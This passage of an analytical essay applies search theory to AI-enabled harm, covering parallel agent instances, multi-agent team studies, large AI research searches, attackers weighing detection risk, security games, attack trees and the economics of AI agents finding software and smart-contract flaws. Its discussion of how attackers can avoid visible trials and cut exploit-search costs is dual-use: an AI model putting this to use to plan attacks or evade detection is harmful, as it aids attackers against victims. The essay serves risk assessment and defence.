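With rounds of ten, the agent finishes in a tenth of the time and loses almost nothing, because it wastes at most nine looks. With rounds of 100, it finishes even sooner but wastes more looks. When waiting carries no penalty, the option it accepts has an average severity of about 5.6 or 5.7 whatever the round size, so parallel search brings the harm sooner without making it much worse.

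Parallel search also increases severity when waiting greatly reduces an agent's payoff. If each hour reduces the payoff by 0.1, an agent that looks at one option at a time stops after about nine hours, on average, with a severity of 3.2. An agent that looks at 100 options at a time reaches 5.6. Parallel instances therefore make the most difference to an agent in a hurry, such as one with a deadline or one that expects others to stop it.

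Having thousands of instances available doesn't make it worthwhile to use them all. In this example, a round of 1,000 looks would have a search cost of 10, while the best option found would be worth only about 7.5 on average.

### When the instances think alike

These calculations treat every option as an independent draw. But instances of one model have the same training, so they tend to have similar ideas and similar blind spots. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the value of instance i's option is

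X<sub>i</sub> = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · Y<sub>i</sub>

where S is common to all the instances, Y<sub>i</sub> belongs to one instance alone, and all of these follow independent bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The values of any two instances' options then have a correlation of ρ. Picking the best option means picking the largest Y<sub>i</sub>, since S is the same for all of them. S averages zero, so

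E[best of n] = √(1 − ρ) × E[best of n independent draws]

The table applies this to 10,000 instances.

| Correlation ρ | Average value of the best option | Independent instances that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.45 | about 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | about 190 |
| 0.8 | 1.72 | about 15 |

If instances have a correlation of 0.5, running 10,000 of them adds less to a search than running 200 independent ones, and running a million adds only about as much as 2,000 independent ones. With 10,000 instances, reducing the correlation to 0.2 would help as much as increasing their number to a million.

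Similar instances also succeed and fail together, which makes the result of any one search less predictable. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 10,000 still beats 3.85, the average best result for independent instances, about 6 per cent of the time.

Repetition lowers the value of the best option proportionally more when values are heavy-tailed. Suppose 10,000 instances come up with only 100 different options between them. If values are exponential with a mean of 1, the best option is worth about 5.2 on average, compared with 9.8 if all 10,000 options were different. If values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the best option is worth only about a tenth as much on average as the best of 10,000 different options.

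The instances may also share errors of judgement. If their errors about an option have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of their opinions leaves an error at least 71 per cent as large as one instance's.

### How quickly new ideas run out

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for several distinct strategies for each of 80 competition mathematics problems. Users of Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community, had published 217 strategies for these problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem but found only 150 of these strategies, and the other three models found fewer.

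The researchers ran all four models three times on 20 of the problems. The number of distinct strategies rose from 144 after the first run to 167 after the second and 177 after the third. People had published only 55 strategies for the 20 problems, and the models found only 50 new ones across all 80 problems, so these totals seem to count a strategy once for each model that found it.

Competition problems may have few good strategies, in which case ideas would run out more slowly on open-ended problems. But after three runs, even the most successful model had found only 39 of the 55 known strategies.

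### Teams that share a budget

Instances can also divide up a job and talk to each other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark, and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial.

The best teams did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question. The worst did 70 per cent worse on a planning task in the video game Minecraft, where each step depended on earlier ones. Across all the benchmarks and types of team, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent on average.

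Coordination used up much of the budget. The number of turns per task rose faster than the number of agents, from about seven for a single agent to an estimated 157 for a team of ten. Kim and colleagues concluded that, on a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left to reason well. They found that teams tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

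These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the limit of three or four agents may not apply to larger budgets. In a separate test with teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. In the type of team with the lowest overall success rate, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers, whereas a best-of-n search would have chosen the best one.

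In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a search. Their agents repeatedly edited a computer program, received a score and tried to improve it. For each of four tasks, the researchers spent the same budget, $20 or $40, on a single agent, on four agents that couldn't see each other's work, and on a team of four that could. They also made the team start afresh from its best program three times during each run. The table shows average final results over three runs.

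| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with fresh starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest, score in thousands (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Speeding up code, processor cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Puzzle solver, score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model, error (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

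Four separate agents beat one on three of the four tasks. In the second half of the budget, their results nearly levelled off on the programming contest (a 1.2 per cent improvement) and the task of speeding up code (2.4 per cent), but kept improving on the puzzle.

Splitting a fixed budget between four agents improved the result here because each agent's earlier attempts influenced its later ones. If looks were independent draws, splitting the budget would only save time. As an agent's record of past work grew, its edits shrank from about 100 lines to a few, and it reasoned less before each one.

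Some agents nearly stopped searching. On the code-speeding task, 532 of the single agents' 763 turns produced no new program, yet used two thirds of the money. In all but one of these turns, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and declared that it could get no further. One agent decided it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 cycles, but it later got down to 1,644, and the team with fresh starts reached 1,077. An agent may therefore stop far from the maximum because it wrongly believes it is close, even when it has money left.

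### Making the instances more different

Tan and colleagues call the fresh starts *forgetting*. Every agent discards its conversation and all its earlier programs, then restarts from the best program the team has found. On average, the team with forgetting did 10 per cent better than the four separate agents and 22 per cent better than the single agent.

To test forgetting separately, they took agents whose scores had levelled off on the programming contest and either let them continue or made them forget. A team that continued gained 1.4 per cent for $24.67, while a team that forgot gained 9.2 per cent for $15.32. Forgetting cost less partly because agents with shorter histories have less text to process. The gains varied widely between runs, and there were only three runs of each kind. In the main contest runs, forgetting helped less each time, raising the score by 11.2 per cent the first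 time and 1.7 per cent the third.

Tan and colleagues cite research showing that communication between agents spreads improvements over a long search, but makes their proposals more similar as soon as they read one another's solutions. Before the first forgetting, the communicating team was 13 per cent ahead of the separate agents on the puzzle and slightly behind them on the programming contest.

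Using different models also adds variety. In the study of mathematical strategies, the four models together found 175 of the 217 published strategies, 25 more than the best model alone. But variety may not be worth having if it comes from weaker models. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in teams with a coordinator, success rates were on average 12.6 percentage points lower than with the strong model alone. In teams of equals that debated their answers, mixing raised success rates by 2 points, a gain the researchers attribute largely to the stronger model.

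None of these studies estimated the correlation between instances, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many independent searchers each team was equivalent to.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger team of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether speeds in a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

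A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 ran the whole time, they did as much work as one agent would do in about a century. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. Each agent therefore wrote about 2,700 times the token budget of an entire team in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, so the limit they found for small budgets is weak evidence about a search like this one.

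Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million, which is similar to Bubeck's estimate. However, OpenAI used a stronger internal model and hasn't published its running costs.

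OpenAI ran 10,000 copies and coordinated their search. It told some groups to look for a proof that flows always stay smooth and others to look for a proof that they can break down, and it encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and later passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. It was therefore searching in rounds, as in Morgan and Manning's theory, and using what it learned in one round to plan the next.

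The agents also had human work to build on. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to make a fluid's motion break down, but it required an outside force that wasn't smooth. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had taken its research direction from his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. Axios also reports that OpenAI denies using their data to find the proof but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

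It is hard to say how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI hasn't reported running the same model on the problem with 100 or 1,000 agents, and it switched to a further-trained version during the search. Still, the result shows that a very large group can coordinate well enough to solve an extremely hard problem, at least with a strong model and a budget of millions of dollars.

### Why a computer could check the proof

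Large searches produce many wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a correct proof and a one in 100 chance of writing a convincing but faulty one. On average, they will produce one correct proof and about 100 faulty ones, and mathematicians might need months to find the mistakes in each faulty proof.

OpenAI avoided this problem by having GPT-6 Astra translate the proof into Lean so that a computer could verify it. The translation and checking took 17 hours. A faulty argument can't pass this test by sounding convincing. Only one of the 10,000 agents has to contribute the missing idea for the search to succeed.

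People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended, but this takes far less work than checking the proof, and it doesn't depend on how many agents took part. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem also specified exactly what would count as a solution before the search began.

### A discovery that needs a laboratory

Anthropic ran a large biology search the same month, with a less conclusive result. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched a huge DNA database. They found an enzyme system with repeated DNA sequences similar to those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent noticed the repeats by eye.

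A computer can confirm that the repeats are in the database, but this doesn't reveal what the enzymes do. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), last updated on 7 October, still describes the function as unknown. Anthropic plans to test its agents' hypotheses experimentally in its own laboratory. The company points out that scientists first noticed CRISPR itself as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. An unexplained pattern can therefore turn out to be extremely useful, but the agents had no score for predicting whether this one would.

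The difference between proposing candidates and testing them matters more as the number of agents grows. Suppose each of 950 agents proposes one enzyme system and a laboratory can test ten a week. Testing them all would take nearly two years. Ten times as many agents could make their proposals just as quickly, but testing those proposals would take about 18 years.

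## Attackers as searchers with limited budgets

Attackers choose among options much as Pandora does, but other people want to stop them, so each trial may get them caught. Many of them also want something narrower than the greatest possible harm, such as money. Both facts affect how much more extreme their outcomes become when searching becomes easier.

### Getting caught in the middle of a search

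Weitzman allowed for this in a footnote. The model discounts rewards that arrive late, and the footnote points out that the same discount can represent the chance that opening a box causes "a catastrophic accident", which cancels all rewards and ends the search. Getting caught is an accident of this kind. If it happens with probability d at each trial, the reservation value z solves

c = (1 − d) × E[max(X − z, 0)] − d × z

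The first term on the right is the expected gain from one more look if nothing goes wrong. The second is the expected loss of the option the attacker already has. When computing is free, c is 0 and the attacker stops where the two terms are equal.

If values are exponential with mean 1, the average gain is e<sup>−z</sup>, so z × e<sup>z</sup> = (1 − d)/d. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything at each trial gives a reservation value of 3.4, and a 0.1 per cent chance gives 5.2. If computing were free and there were no risk, the attacker would never stop. The table compares these figures with the earlier ones for a search cost of 0.01 and no risk.

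| Distribution of values | z at c = 0.01, no risk | z with free looks, 1% risk | z with free looks, 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 3 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 2 | 100 | 9.9 | 32 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 1.4 | 990,000 | 51 | 270 |

The risk of getting caught restrains a search most when option values have a heavy tail. A search cost is the same whatever the attacker has found so far, but the expected loss from getting caught grows with the value of the option in hand. An attacker who takes a 1 per cent risk of getting caught loses 10 on average if that option is worth 1,000, but only 0.05 if it is worth 5.

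Once each trial carries a risk of discovery, cheaper computing makes little difference. If values are exponentially distributed, a 1 per cent risk per trial and a search cost of 0.01 give a reservation value of 3.2, and making the computing free raises it only to 3.4. Running the trials in parallel doesn't help either, because 100 visible trials carry a 63 per cent chance of discovery whether they take an hour or a year.

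Many of these attackers get caught before they find an option they would accept. With a 1 per cent risk, this happens to 23 per cent of them if values are exponential and to half if values are Pareto with an exponent of 2. Attackers who underrate the risk search for longer and get caught more often. In the exponential case, about two thirds get caught if they plan for a 0.1 per cent risk when it is really 1 per cent.

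The calculation assumes that an attacker who gets caught loses only the planned attack. A punishment works like an extra search cost equal to its severity times the chance of receiving it. If the punishment is as bad for the attacker as losing an option worth 10, the reservation value in the exponential case falls from 3.4 to 2.1.

The risk also affects attackers with fixed needs. In the earlier example, where only one option in 10,000 was good enough, cheaper search raised the chance of finding one to 63 per cent. With a 1 per cent risk at each trial, the chance is only about 1 per cent, even if the attacker can search indefinitely.

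Detection can limit a search after computing costs vanish, but only if someone can see the trials. Suppose an attacker searches in private and risks getting caught only when carrying out the chosen option. That risk reduces the expected value of every option by the same proportion. With exponential values and a search cost of 0.01, a 50 per cent chance of failure lowers the reservation value only from 4.6 to 3.9, and cheaper computing can still raise it without limit.

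Some attackers keep every gain and continue until somebody stops them. Weitzman solved a problem of this type, in which a gold-mining machine may break down for good after each mine. The best policy is to dig next in the mine with the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. For example, a mine with 30 units and a 2 per cent risk should be dug before one with 100 units and a 10 per cent risk. A repeat offender therefore has a reason to start with small, safe gains, whereas Pandora tries long shots early because she can keep only one reward.

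### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Researchers who study how to place guards or inspections often use *security games*, in which a defender divides limited protection among several targets and an attacker then chooses one. The simplest versions assume that the attacker always picks the best target. A *quantal response* model makes the choice partly random, so that better targets are only more likely. As *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) explains, a parameter λ represents how rational the attacker is, and the predicted choice approaches the best one as λ rises. In the usual form, the probability of attacking target i is

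p<sub>i</sub> ∝ exp(λU<sub>i</sub>)

where U<sub>i</sub> is what the attacker expects to gain there. This is Ortega and Braun's formula with equal base probabilities.

Suppose three targets are worth 10, 8 and 5 to the attacker. At λ = 0, the attacker is equally likely to choose any of them. At λ = 0.5, the chances are 69, 25 and 6 per cent, so a defender who protects only the best target leaves nearly a third of attacks unopposed. At λ = 2, the attacker picks the best target 98 per cent of the time.

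Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, tested such models on online workers and security intelligence experts who played the attacker. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019), which reuses the data, describes two settings, one with 8 targets and 3 units of protection and the other with 24 targets and 9 units. Each setting had 44 games, with 30 to 45 recorded attacks per game.

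In the model that Nguyen and colleagues tested, people judge a target by a weighted sum of its visible features, such as its reward, its penalty and its chance of being guarded, rather than by working out their expected gain. The fitted weight on the chance of being guarded was −8.23, which implies that raising that chance by ten percentage points cuts the odds of an attack on the target by more than half.

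The experts chose more rationally than the online workers. Even so, defences planned around the quantal response model did better than defences planned for a perfectly rational attacker. They had a smaller advantage over a method that limits the damage from unexpected choices without modelling the attacker. A game on a screen is a weak test of how people behave when the stakes are high, and according to the later study, the players' choices may also have depended on where a target appeared on the screen.

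*Level-k* models instead limit how many steps ahead a player reasons. A level-0 player picks at random, and players at higher levels assume their opponents are at lower ones. Sanjab and Saad (2016), in *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, applied this idea to a simulated power grid, with higher levels representing attackers who estimate more accurately how much each failure would cost. The defender did better by planning for a mixture of levels than by playing the best strategy against a fully rational attacker. The benefit shrank as the attacker's computing ability rose.

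AI could make attackers behave more like the fully rational ones in these models by raising λ or by adding levels of reasoning. A defence that relies on attackers' mistakes may therefore become less effective over time, and this decline may be hard to predict from data on past attacks.

Assuming the worst straight away also has a drawback. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained two automated defenders for a simulated network of 50 computers. One practised against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and the other against an attacker with all the defender's information. They then ran 500 trials against each type of attacker.

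The defender that had trained against the all-knowing attacker did worse on average. It chose the response with the largest penalty, restoring a computer to its original state, 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the other defender. It had learned to keep its losses small rather than to remove the attacker. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating an attacker's knowledge leads defenders to overreact to false alarms.

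The pessimistic defender's worse average may be partly due to the training method, since longer training made the defender worse when a good method should have improved it. An average also counts every loss equally, so a defender whose main aim is to avoid a catastrophe might accept a worse average in return for a better worst case.

### The greatest damage for a given budget

An attacker may know exactly what each step costs and does but still have to work out which steps to combine. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) studied this problem in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*. An *attack tree* is a diagram of how basic steps combine into larger results. A result may need all of several steps or any one of them.

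In their example, an attacker can take three steps against an imaginary factory, which cost 1, 2 and 3 units. The first does $200,000 of damage and the second does $10,000. The third does nothing alone but brings the total to $310,000 when combined with the second. The maximum damage is therefore $200,000 with a budget of 1, $210,000 with a budget of 3, and $310,000 with a budget of 5, after which further spending adds nothing. To do the most damage with 5 units, an attacker has to skip the first step, which looks like the best value, because paying for it leaves too little for the other two.

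Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga proved that finding the greatest damage an attacker can do within a budget is *NP-complete*. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and checking every combination of steps soon becomes impractical, since 50 possible steps give about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations. An attacker who knows every possible step can therefore still miss the most damaging combination they can afford.

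But a problem that is hard in general can still be easy in most cases that come up. When no step or intermediate result feeds into more than one larger result, their method finds every best trade-off between cost and damage in less than 0.1 seconds, where checking every combination took hours. For other diagrams, they used standard optimization software, which was also much faster than checking every combination. NP-completeness is therefore weak protection against an attacker who has a computer and an accurate diagram. Getting an accurate diagram is probably harder than doing the computation, because it requires knowing the cost and effect of every step.

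They also solved the reverse problem of finding the cheapest attack that does at least a given amount of damage. This suits an attacker with limited aims. Someone who wants to do $100,000 of damage to the factory would choose the first step, the cheapest attack that does enough, and would cause $200,000 of damage.

### More attacks or worse attacks

When search takes less effort, harm can increase because attackers go after targets that were not worth attacking before, and because they keep searching until they find a more severe attack than they would have settled for previously.

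Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, analysed how much effort a profit-seeking attacker puts into one target. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a success is worth G. The attacker chooses the number of attempts y to maximize

G × [1 − (1 − s)<sup>y</sup>] − cy

An attack doesn't pay if s, the share of attempts that succeed, is below 1 − e<sup>−c/G</sup>, where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the value of a success. When a success is worth $1,000 and an attempt costs $10, the attacker ignores any target on which fewer than about 1 per cent of attempts succeed. If an attempt costs $1, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent, so some better-protected targets become worth attacking.

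An attacker spends at most 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the potential gain, even on the target that attracts the most effort. If the potential gain is $1,000 and each attempt costs $10, that target is one where each attempt has a 2.7 per cent chance of success, and the attacker makes up to 37 attempts. Attackers make fewer attempts on safer targets, where attempts seldom succeed, and on weaker ones, where a few attempts are enough.

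To compare the two effects, suppose target values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α and harm is proportional to value. One attacker wants money and attacks every target worth more than it costs to attack. Another wants to make a single attack as severe as possible and searches until they find a target worth at least the reservation value. The table shows what happens when both kinds of cost fall tenfold.

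| Exponent α | Targets worth attacking | Total harm from attacking them all | Severity at which the single attacker stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times as many | 100 times as much | 3.2 times as high |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 10 times as much | 10 times as high |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much | 100 times as high |

As the search cost c falls, the total harm from many attacks grows in proportion to c<sup>−(α−1)</sup>, and the single attacker's stopping point grows in proportion to c<sup>−1/(α−1)</sup>. The two exponents are equal when α is 2. When the tail is thinner (α above 2), a lower search cost mainly adds attacks. When it is heavier, a few valuable targets account for most of the total harm and were already worth attacking at the higher cost, so a lower search cost mainly makes the worst attack worse.

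The stopping points assume the single attacker can search for as long as is worthwhile. If the budget is fixed instead, a tenfold fall in search cost makes the best option found only 10<sup>1/α</sup> times as severe, and the two effects are equal at an exponent of about 1.6. Deaths from terrorist attacks correspond to an exponent of 1.4, which is below both limits. If harmful options are distributed like those deaths, worse attacks are the larger concern, but the data combine groups with very different resources.

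Both effects eventually level off, because the number of attacks stops growing once every target is worth attacking and severity can't exceed the maximum. Attackers with limited aims also contribute much less to the second effect.

### What a successful search costs in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the best data on search costs. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers once protected most software. Finding a flaw takes roughly the same effort no matter how many people use the program, so attackers concentrated on popular ones. If AI agents make finding flaws cheap, attackers can also profit from the "long tail" of small, neglected programs.

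Zhuo and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the highest total profit from many victims rather than the most damage to any one of them. Such an attacker can tolerate a very low success rate if attempts are cheap enough. Zhuo and colleagues also expect agents to tailor attacks to each victim, which would make each attack more severe as well as increase the number of attacks.

In a study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured the economics of this kind of search. They studied *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically, so a flaw has a dollar value. In October 2025, they ran an agent based on GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. All the tests ran in simulators, and no real money moved.

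The agent found two profitable flaws. A run cost $1.22 on average, and the whole search cost $3,476, or $1,738 per success. The average success was worth $1,847, for a profit of $109 per success. That profit equals the reservation value of one of these contracts under Weitzman's formula for a box with a single possible reward, R − c/p. With only two successes, the true average cost per success could easily be anywhere from $500 to $14,000, so the result doesn't establish that such a search would make money in the long run.

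However, if each run cost a tenth as much, the profit per success would rise from $109 to about $1,670. Searching smaller contracts would also become profitable. Xiao and colleagues examined only contracts with at least $1,000 available to trade, which left out about 20,650 of the 23,500 that met their other conditions. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a success fell by 70 per cent.

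The values were also heavy-tailed. In a separate test on contracts with flaws that attackers had already exploited, the models succeeded on 19 that were too recent to be in their training data. Two of the 19 accounted for 92 per cent of the $4.6 million total. If the values had been exponentially distributed, the top two would have accounted for about a third of the total on average.

A flaw's value depended mostly on how much money the contract held and had no meaningful correlation with the flaw's complexity. An attacker can look up that amount before attacking and start with the richest contracts, much as Pandora starts with the highest reservation value. A stronger model also got more money out of the same flaw. In simulated attacks on one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million.

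Published costs of finding flaws in other software depend on what counts as a success. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, reviewed Anthropic's figures. A search of 1,000 runs with its Mythos Preview model cost under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, the upper limit on the average cost per finding is between $417 and $833. The run that found the best-known flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

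Turning a flaw into a working attack costs more than finding the flaw. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice, or about $2,000 per success. Both attacks were crude and worked only in a test version of the browser with some protections removed. In 2024, by contrast, one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Pesoli and colleagues argue that buyers pay such prices for reliability, secrecy and exclusive use, so cheaper discovery of flaws won't necessarily bring prices down.

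### Do attackers need new flaws?

Pesoli and colleagues also argue that making new flaws easier to find doesn't make attackers proportionally more capable. Attackers use the easiest reliable method, and using a stolen password or a flaw the victim never fixed is often easier than finding a new flaw. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20 per cent of data breaches began with a software flaw of any kind, 22 per cent with stolen login details and 16 per cent with deceptive messages.

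In search theory terms, new flaws add to a set of options that already contains good ones. If a known method costs $500 and works just as well, reducing the cost of a new flaw from $10,000 to $1,000 doesn't change the attacker's choice. Reducing it to $400 does, but saves the attacker only $100.

Software flaws have since become the most common starting point for breaches, at 31 per cent, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that stolen login details have fallen to 13 per cent. But most flaws that attackers use are still not new, and CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers attribute the rise more to slow repairs than to AI. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of critical flaws in 2025, down 12 percentage points from the year before.

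Verizon's findings suggest that AI is leading to more attacks of familiar kinds. The median attacker in its data used AI for 15 known techniques, and TechTarget reports that fewer than 2.5 per cent of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Insurance Journal quotes the Verizon report's conclusion that AI is mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect".

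Extortion figures also fit this pattern. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was involved in 48 per cent of breaches, up from 44 per cent. The median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875, and nearly 70 per cent of victims paid nothing. The worst attacks could still be getting worse, because a median doesn't show how large the largest payments were. The percentages also don't show how many breaches there were.

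The data cover November 2024 to October 2025, so they miss the strongest current models. More recent reports suggest that attacks have become faster and more automated. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found an AI system that attacked flaws without human input. Fixes for those flaws were already available, which supports the argument that attackers don't need new flaws. In *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026), a consultant seeking help for companies hit by AI-assisted attacks found that the specialist firms had no capacity left. This is one person's experience over one weekend, but a shortage of responders is what one would expect if attacks are increasing quickly.

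### Defenders can search too

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and they often need much less searching. The developer of a smart contract can check it for about $1.22 a run, while an attacker who doesn't know which contracts are flawed needs about 1,400 runs to find a profitable one. A single run may miss a flaw, but 100 runs would cost the developer only $122.

Defenders must also check each reported flaw and repair the real ones, and Pesoli and colleagues expect this work to become their main constraint as reports get cheaper to produce. When Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to examine Firefox, the company submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, accepted 22 as real security flaws. If an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour needs half an hour to two hours to check each report, checking all 112 costs $5,600 to $56,000, which could easily exceed the cost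 of running the model.

A well-staffed organisation can deal with many reports. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 that Mythos Preview had found. Volunteers who maintain free software may be unable to keep up, and some neglected programs have nobody to receive a report. When Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the two flawed contracts, one didn't reply and they found no way to contact the other. Cheaper search therefore helps defenders least with the many less popular programs that attackers can now afford to search.

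Attackers also need only one working flaw, so defenders have to fix nearly all of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defender fixes 90. If an attacker then searches the original version and finds ten flaws at random, the chance that at least one still works is about 67 per cent. The defender does better if both sides use similar models, because the models will tend to find the same flaws. This similarity makes extra AI instances less useful to a searcher, but it helps a defender who searches first with the model an attacker is likely to use.

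Defenders can also raise attackers' costs without finding every flaw. In Ebel and Mitra's model, they only have to make success unlikely enough that no attack is worth its cost. The cheaper attempts become, the lower the chance of success must be, so protection that deters attackers today may not deter them next year. This approach also has no effect on someone who will accept any cost to do harm.

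### What carries over to physical harm

The theory applies equally to physical harm, but several of the numbers would be very different. The smart-contract agent could test each idea on an exact copy of its target for about a dollar, and an attack that succeeded in the simulator was very likely to work in reality. Someone planning physical harm has no exact copy and still has to spend money and time on materials, equipment and tests.

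The increase in the number of attacks should also be smaller. An attacker can reuse a software method on thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, but each physical attack needs its own materials and people. Defenders lose the same advantage, because a software fix can reach every user within days, while they have to build physical protection site by site.

An attacker who wants money, attention or a concession has no more reason to seek the worst possible outcome in the physical world than online. Probably few attackers do seek it, but the effort and expense that deter people looking for a profit will deter them less.

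The risk of detection may limit physical searches more than digital ones, because other people can notice purchases, deliveries and tests. If each physical trial has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered, the earlier calculation applies, and the reservation value in the exponential case can't exceed 3.4 even if computing is free.

AI may weaken this limit by replacing visible trials with private calculation. In the earlier example, testing only the ten most promising of 1,000 options gave most of the benefit of testing them all. If each test carries a 1 per cent risk of getting caught, someone who tests all 1,000 is almost certain to be caught, while someone who tests ten has about a 10 per cent chance. How much protection remains depends on how accurately a computer can predict the results of the tests the attacker skips. Where predictions are poor, the attacker must either run more visible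 tests or act on an estimate that may be badly wrong.
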